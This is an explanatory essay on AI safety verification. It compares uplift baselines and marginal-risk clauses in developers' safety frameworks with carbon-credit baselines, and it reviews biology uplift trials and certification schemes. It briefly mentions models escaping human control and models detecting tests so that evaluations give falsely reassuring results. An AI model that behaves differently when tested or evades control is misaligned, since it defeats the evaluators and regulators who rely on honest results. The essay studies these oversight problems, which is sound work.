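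Gujarat's board could strike off dishonest auditors, but that power alone did not stop false readings. A government may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few replacements. If one of two IVOs lost its licence, the other might not be able to take on all its clients. The bill does require GAO to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

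The single public standard is also not fully uniform, because each IVO proposes its own tests and "benefits outweigh risks" leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Developers could learn which IVO interprets it most generously. The bill instructs the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for assessments, and strict ones could prevent this. If the requirements were too loose, IVOs could end up competing on leniency instead of methods, as can happen with eco-labels that buyers can't tell apart. The public would see only a summary and a redacted report.

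The bill's most promising safeguard against this, though its supporters have given it less attention, is the government's power to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Nothing in the provision prevents the government from giving the job to a different IVO. If officials did that at random and without warning, developers and verifiers would face something close to Gujarat's re-checks. However, the bill leaves this to the government's discretion, and a second team could reproduce a test result more easily than a judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

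## AI safety claims that depend on a baseline

How much danger an AI model adds depends on what people could do without it. If a search engine would have led an attacker to the same instructions, the model has made little difference. Developers therefore often compare a model's risk with a counterfactual, much as forest projects do with deforestation. (The parallel with carbon credits is an inference from the environmental cases, not a finding of AI research.)

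A claim about uplift concerns how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what they could manage with other tools. Whoever designs the study sets the baseline by deciding what those tools are. A claim about marginal risk is that releasing a model adds little danger because similar models are already available. The developer usually sets that baseline by judging its competitors' models. Both claims have the same form:

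**added risk = risk with the model − risk without it**

A high baseline makes an AI developer's results look better, as it does for a forest project. The developer can report less added risk by assuming that attackers would do well even without its model.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks, such as keeping a cell culture alive, that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus.

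The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the control group had only the internet. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the summaries that search engines generate, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

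Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. There were some signs that AI helped, as the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) is also compatible with AI having no effect.

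Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group would complete the core tasks, almost twice the share that did. Without a control group, anyone relying on that forecast would have concluded that AI more than halved people's chances of completing them. But cell culture was much easier without AI than the researchers had expected, and 55% of the control group managed it. Verra's older rainforest baselines were also forecasts, but there was no randomised control group to correct them.

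The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so current ones might help more.

### What the control group may use

Another trial whose control group had no access to AI had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The most likely reason the two trials' results differ is the task, since a chatbot can answer a written question more easily than it can teach someone to handle cells.

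Measured uplift also depends on the control group's resources. For one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave participants a published paper that covered much of what they needed. The researchers think this probably reduced the measured uplift, because people without AI had less searching to do.

Suppose that 30% of beginners succeed at some task with a new model. The measured uplift could be large or small, depending on what the control group is allowed to use:

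| Control group's tools | Control group's success | Measured uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with AI features blocked | 10% | 20 |
| Ordinary search engine with AI summaries | 18% | 12 |
| Best models already available to the public | 27% | 3 |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first row shows how much AI has added in total, and the last shows how much this release alone adds. A verifier who checked only the statistics could approve any of them, just as carbon auditors approved forecasts that the rules allowed.

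Developers sometimes choose the baseline themselves. Amazon's safety framework refers to uplift beyond existing tools "such as internet search", which leaves room for counting other AI models as existing tools. That baseline would have favoured Amazon by making uplift harder to detect. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of weapons-related planning by Amazon staff and outside specialists in which the control group got only a traditional search engine. The study confirmed material uplift for one of four types of weapon.

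A control group without AI is also getting harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use chatbots after hours. In the Boston trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

### Marginal risk: comparing a model with its competitors

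By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the most serious risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has one of the most detailed clauses, which says that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety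 rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying it to its Astra model on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a clause on arguments that the company's own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

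#### The case for and against

The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If an attacker can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, stronger safeguards on a second model cost money without stopping the attack. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

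The argument is most convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing new releases with existing tools, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can make the comparison reliably. A company can't see all of a competitor's safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to underestimate them. An attacker may not know that the more dangerous model exists, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining two models. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second one with the same fault will harm more people. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models have nearly a 2% chance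 that at least one will escape.

#### How small additions accumulate

Even perfectly accurate comparisons could let the total risk grow. Suppose that existing AI models create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Five developers take turns releasing models, and all follow the rule that a new release may add no more than 10% to the risk already present. Each developer releases four models, and each release adds exactly what the rule allows:

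| Release | Risk added (percentage points) | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 | 1.10% |
| 5th | 0.15 | 1.61% |
| 10th | 0.24 | 2.59% |
| 20th | 0.61 | 6.73% |

After 20 releases the risk is almost seven times what it was at the start, though nobody broke the rule or made a mistake. The amount of risk each release may add also grows, because each developer's baseline includes everything the others have released. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe how risk could rise faster, if one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the rest follow.

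OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's would limit such a fall, but the limit depends on the least careful company, so a newcomer with weaker safeguards would lower the limit again.

A fixed baseline would prevent the build-up. If the rule in the example allowed no more than 10% above the original 1%, the second release would break it. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, on novel chemical and biological weapons. It suggests comparing a model's help with a world that has only the best models of 2023. But a fixed limit on total risk could block a careful developer because of risks others had already created.

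Comparisons can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised that if all competitors with highly capable models show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about those competitors.

### Would a certificate change what developers do?

A safety certificate, like a fish label, could be accurate without being additional, since a careful developer deserves one even if it would have been just as careful without certification. Additionality matters if a government offers legal protection in return for a certificate, or counts certificates as evidence that its policy has reduced risk.

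Like California's forest programme, a voluntary AI safety scheme would probably attract companies that already meet most of its requirements, since they have the least to change. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. A certificate that required only a framework and outside assessors would change little at such companies.

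Developers can weaken voluntary commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how safety frameworks change between versions, describes one developer that replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to release them once it had reduced the risk. A certificate that prevented such changes would have an effect even if the developer's behaviour stayed the same. The baseline would then be the weaker commitment the developer would otherwise have adopted, which is hard to observe.

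Comparing developers before and after certification would provide some evidence of the certificate's effect. Suppose that certified developers' models give dangerous answers to 4% of a set of secret test questions before certification and 2% a year later. If the rate for uncertified developers fell from 6% to 3% over the same year, both groups halved their rates. The certified developers were safer to begin with, and the certificate probably made little difference.

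Several kinds of data would help to distinguish a real effect from the enrolment of developers who already complied:

| Data | Sign that certification changed behaviour | Sign that compliant developers enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the same secret tests over time | Certified developers improve more than similar uncertified ones | Both groups improve at the same rate |
| Corrections that verifiers require | Developers make costly changes they hadn't planned | Verifiers ask for little, or for changes already under way |
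| Safety plans filed before applying | Developers add precautions in order to qualify | Existing precautions already meet the standard |
| Later versions of safety frameworks | Certified developers keep commitments that others drop | Both groups drop them equally often |

The records would have to start well before certification, because developers may make most of their improvements in order to qualify, as certified fisheries apparently did.

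Connecticut's pilot may offer a better chance of such a study than the federal FRONTIER Act. If more developers apply than the independent verification organisations (IVOs) can handle at once, the state could ask the IVOs to choose at random who goes first, and compare those developers with the ones still waiting. The FRONTIER Act is compulsory for the largest developers, so careful companies couldn't select themselves into the scheme, but there would be no similar companies outside it to compare with the developers it covers.

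### Where the likeness to carbon baselines breaks down

Uplift researchers can decide at random who gets the model, then use the control group to measure directly how similar people do without it. Forest researchers don't have this advantage and have to find a similar forest for comparison afterwards.

Researchers can also repeat many AI tests. If a developer keeps a copy of the model, a second team can rerun a disputed test on the same system, whereas nobody can go back and survey last year's fish stock. Repeating an uplift trial requires new participants, but another laboratory can use the same tasks and rules. A verifier could also run the trial with two control groups, one using a plain search engine and one using existing models, and publish both results.

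Repeating trials has limits. The Boston trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, when developers had already released newer models. A trial can also be too easy or too hard to reveal much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the work, which left little room for improvement. Models can also increasingly detect tests, so several teams could get the same falsely reassuring result.

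Nobody can randomise whether a model is released to the world, which is what matters most for marginal risk. A trial could give the control group a competitor's model and measure whether the new model helps people more. This would be much better evidence than a developer's opinion of its competitors, but it wouldn't account for the extra people who might misuse the new model or the damage the model might do on its own.
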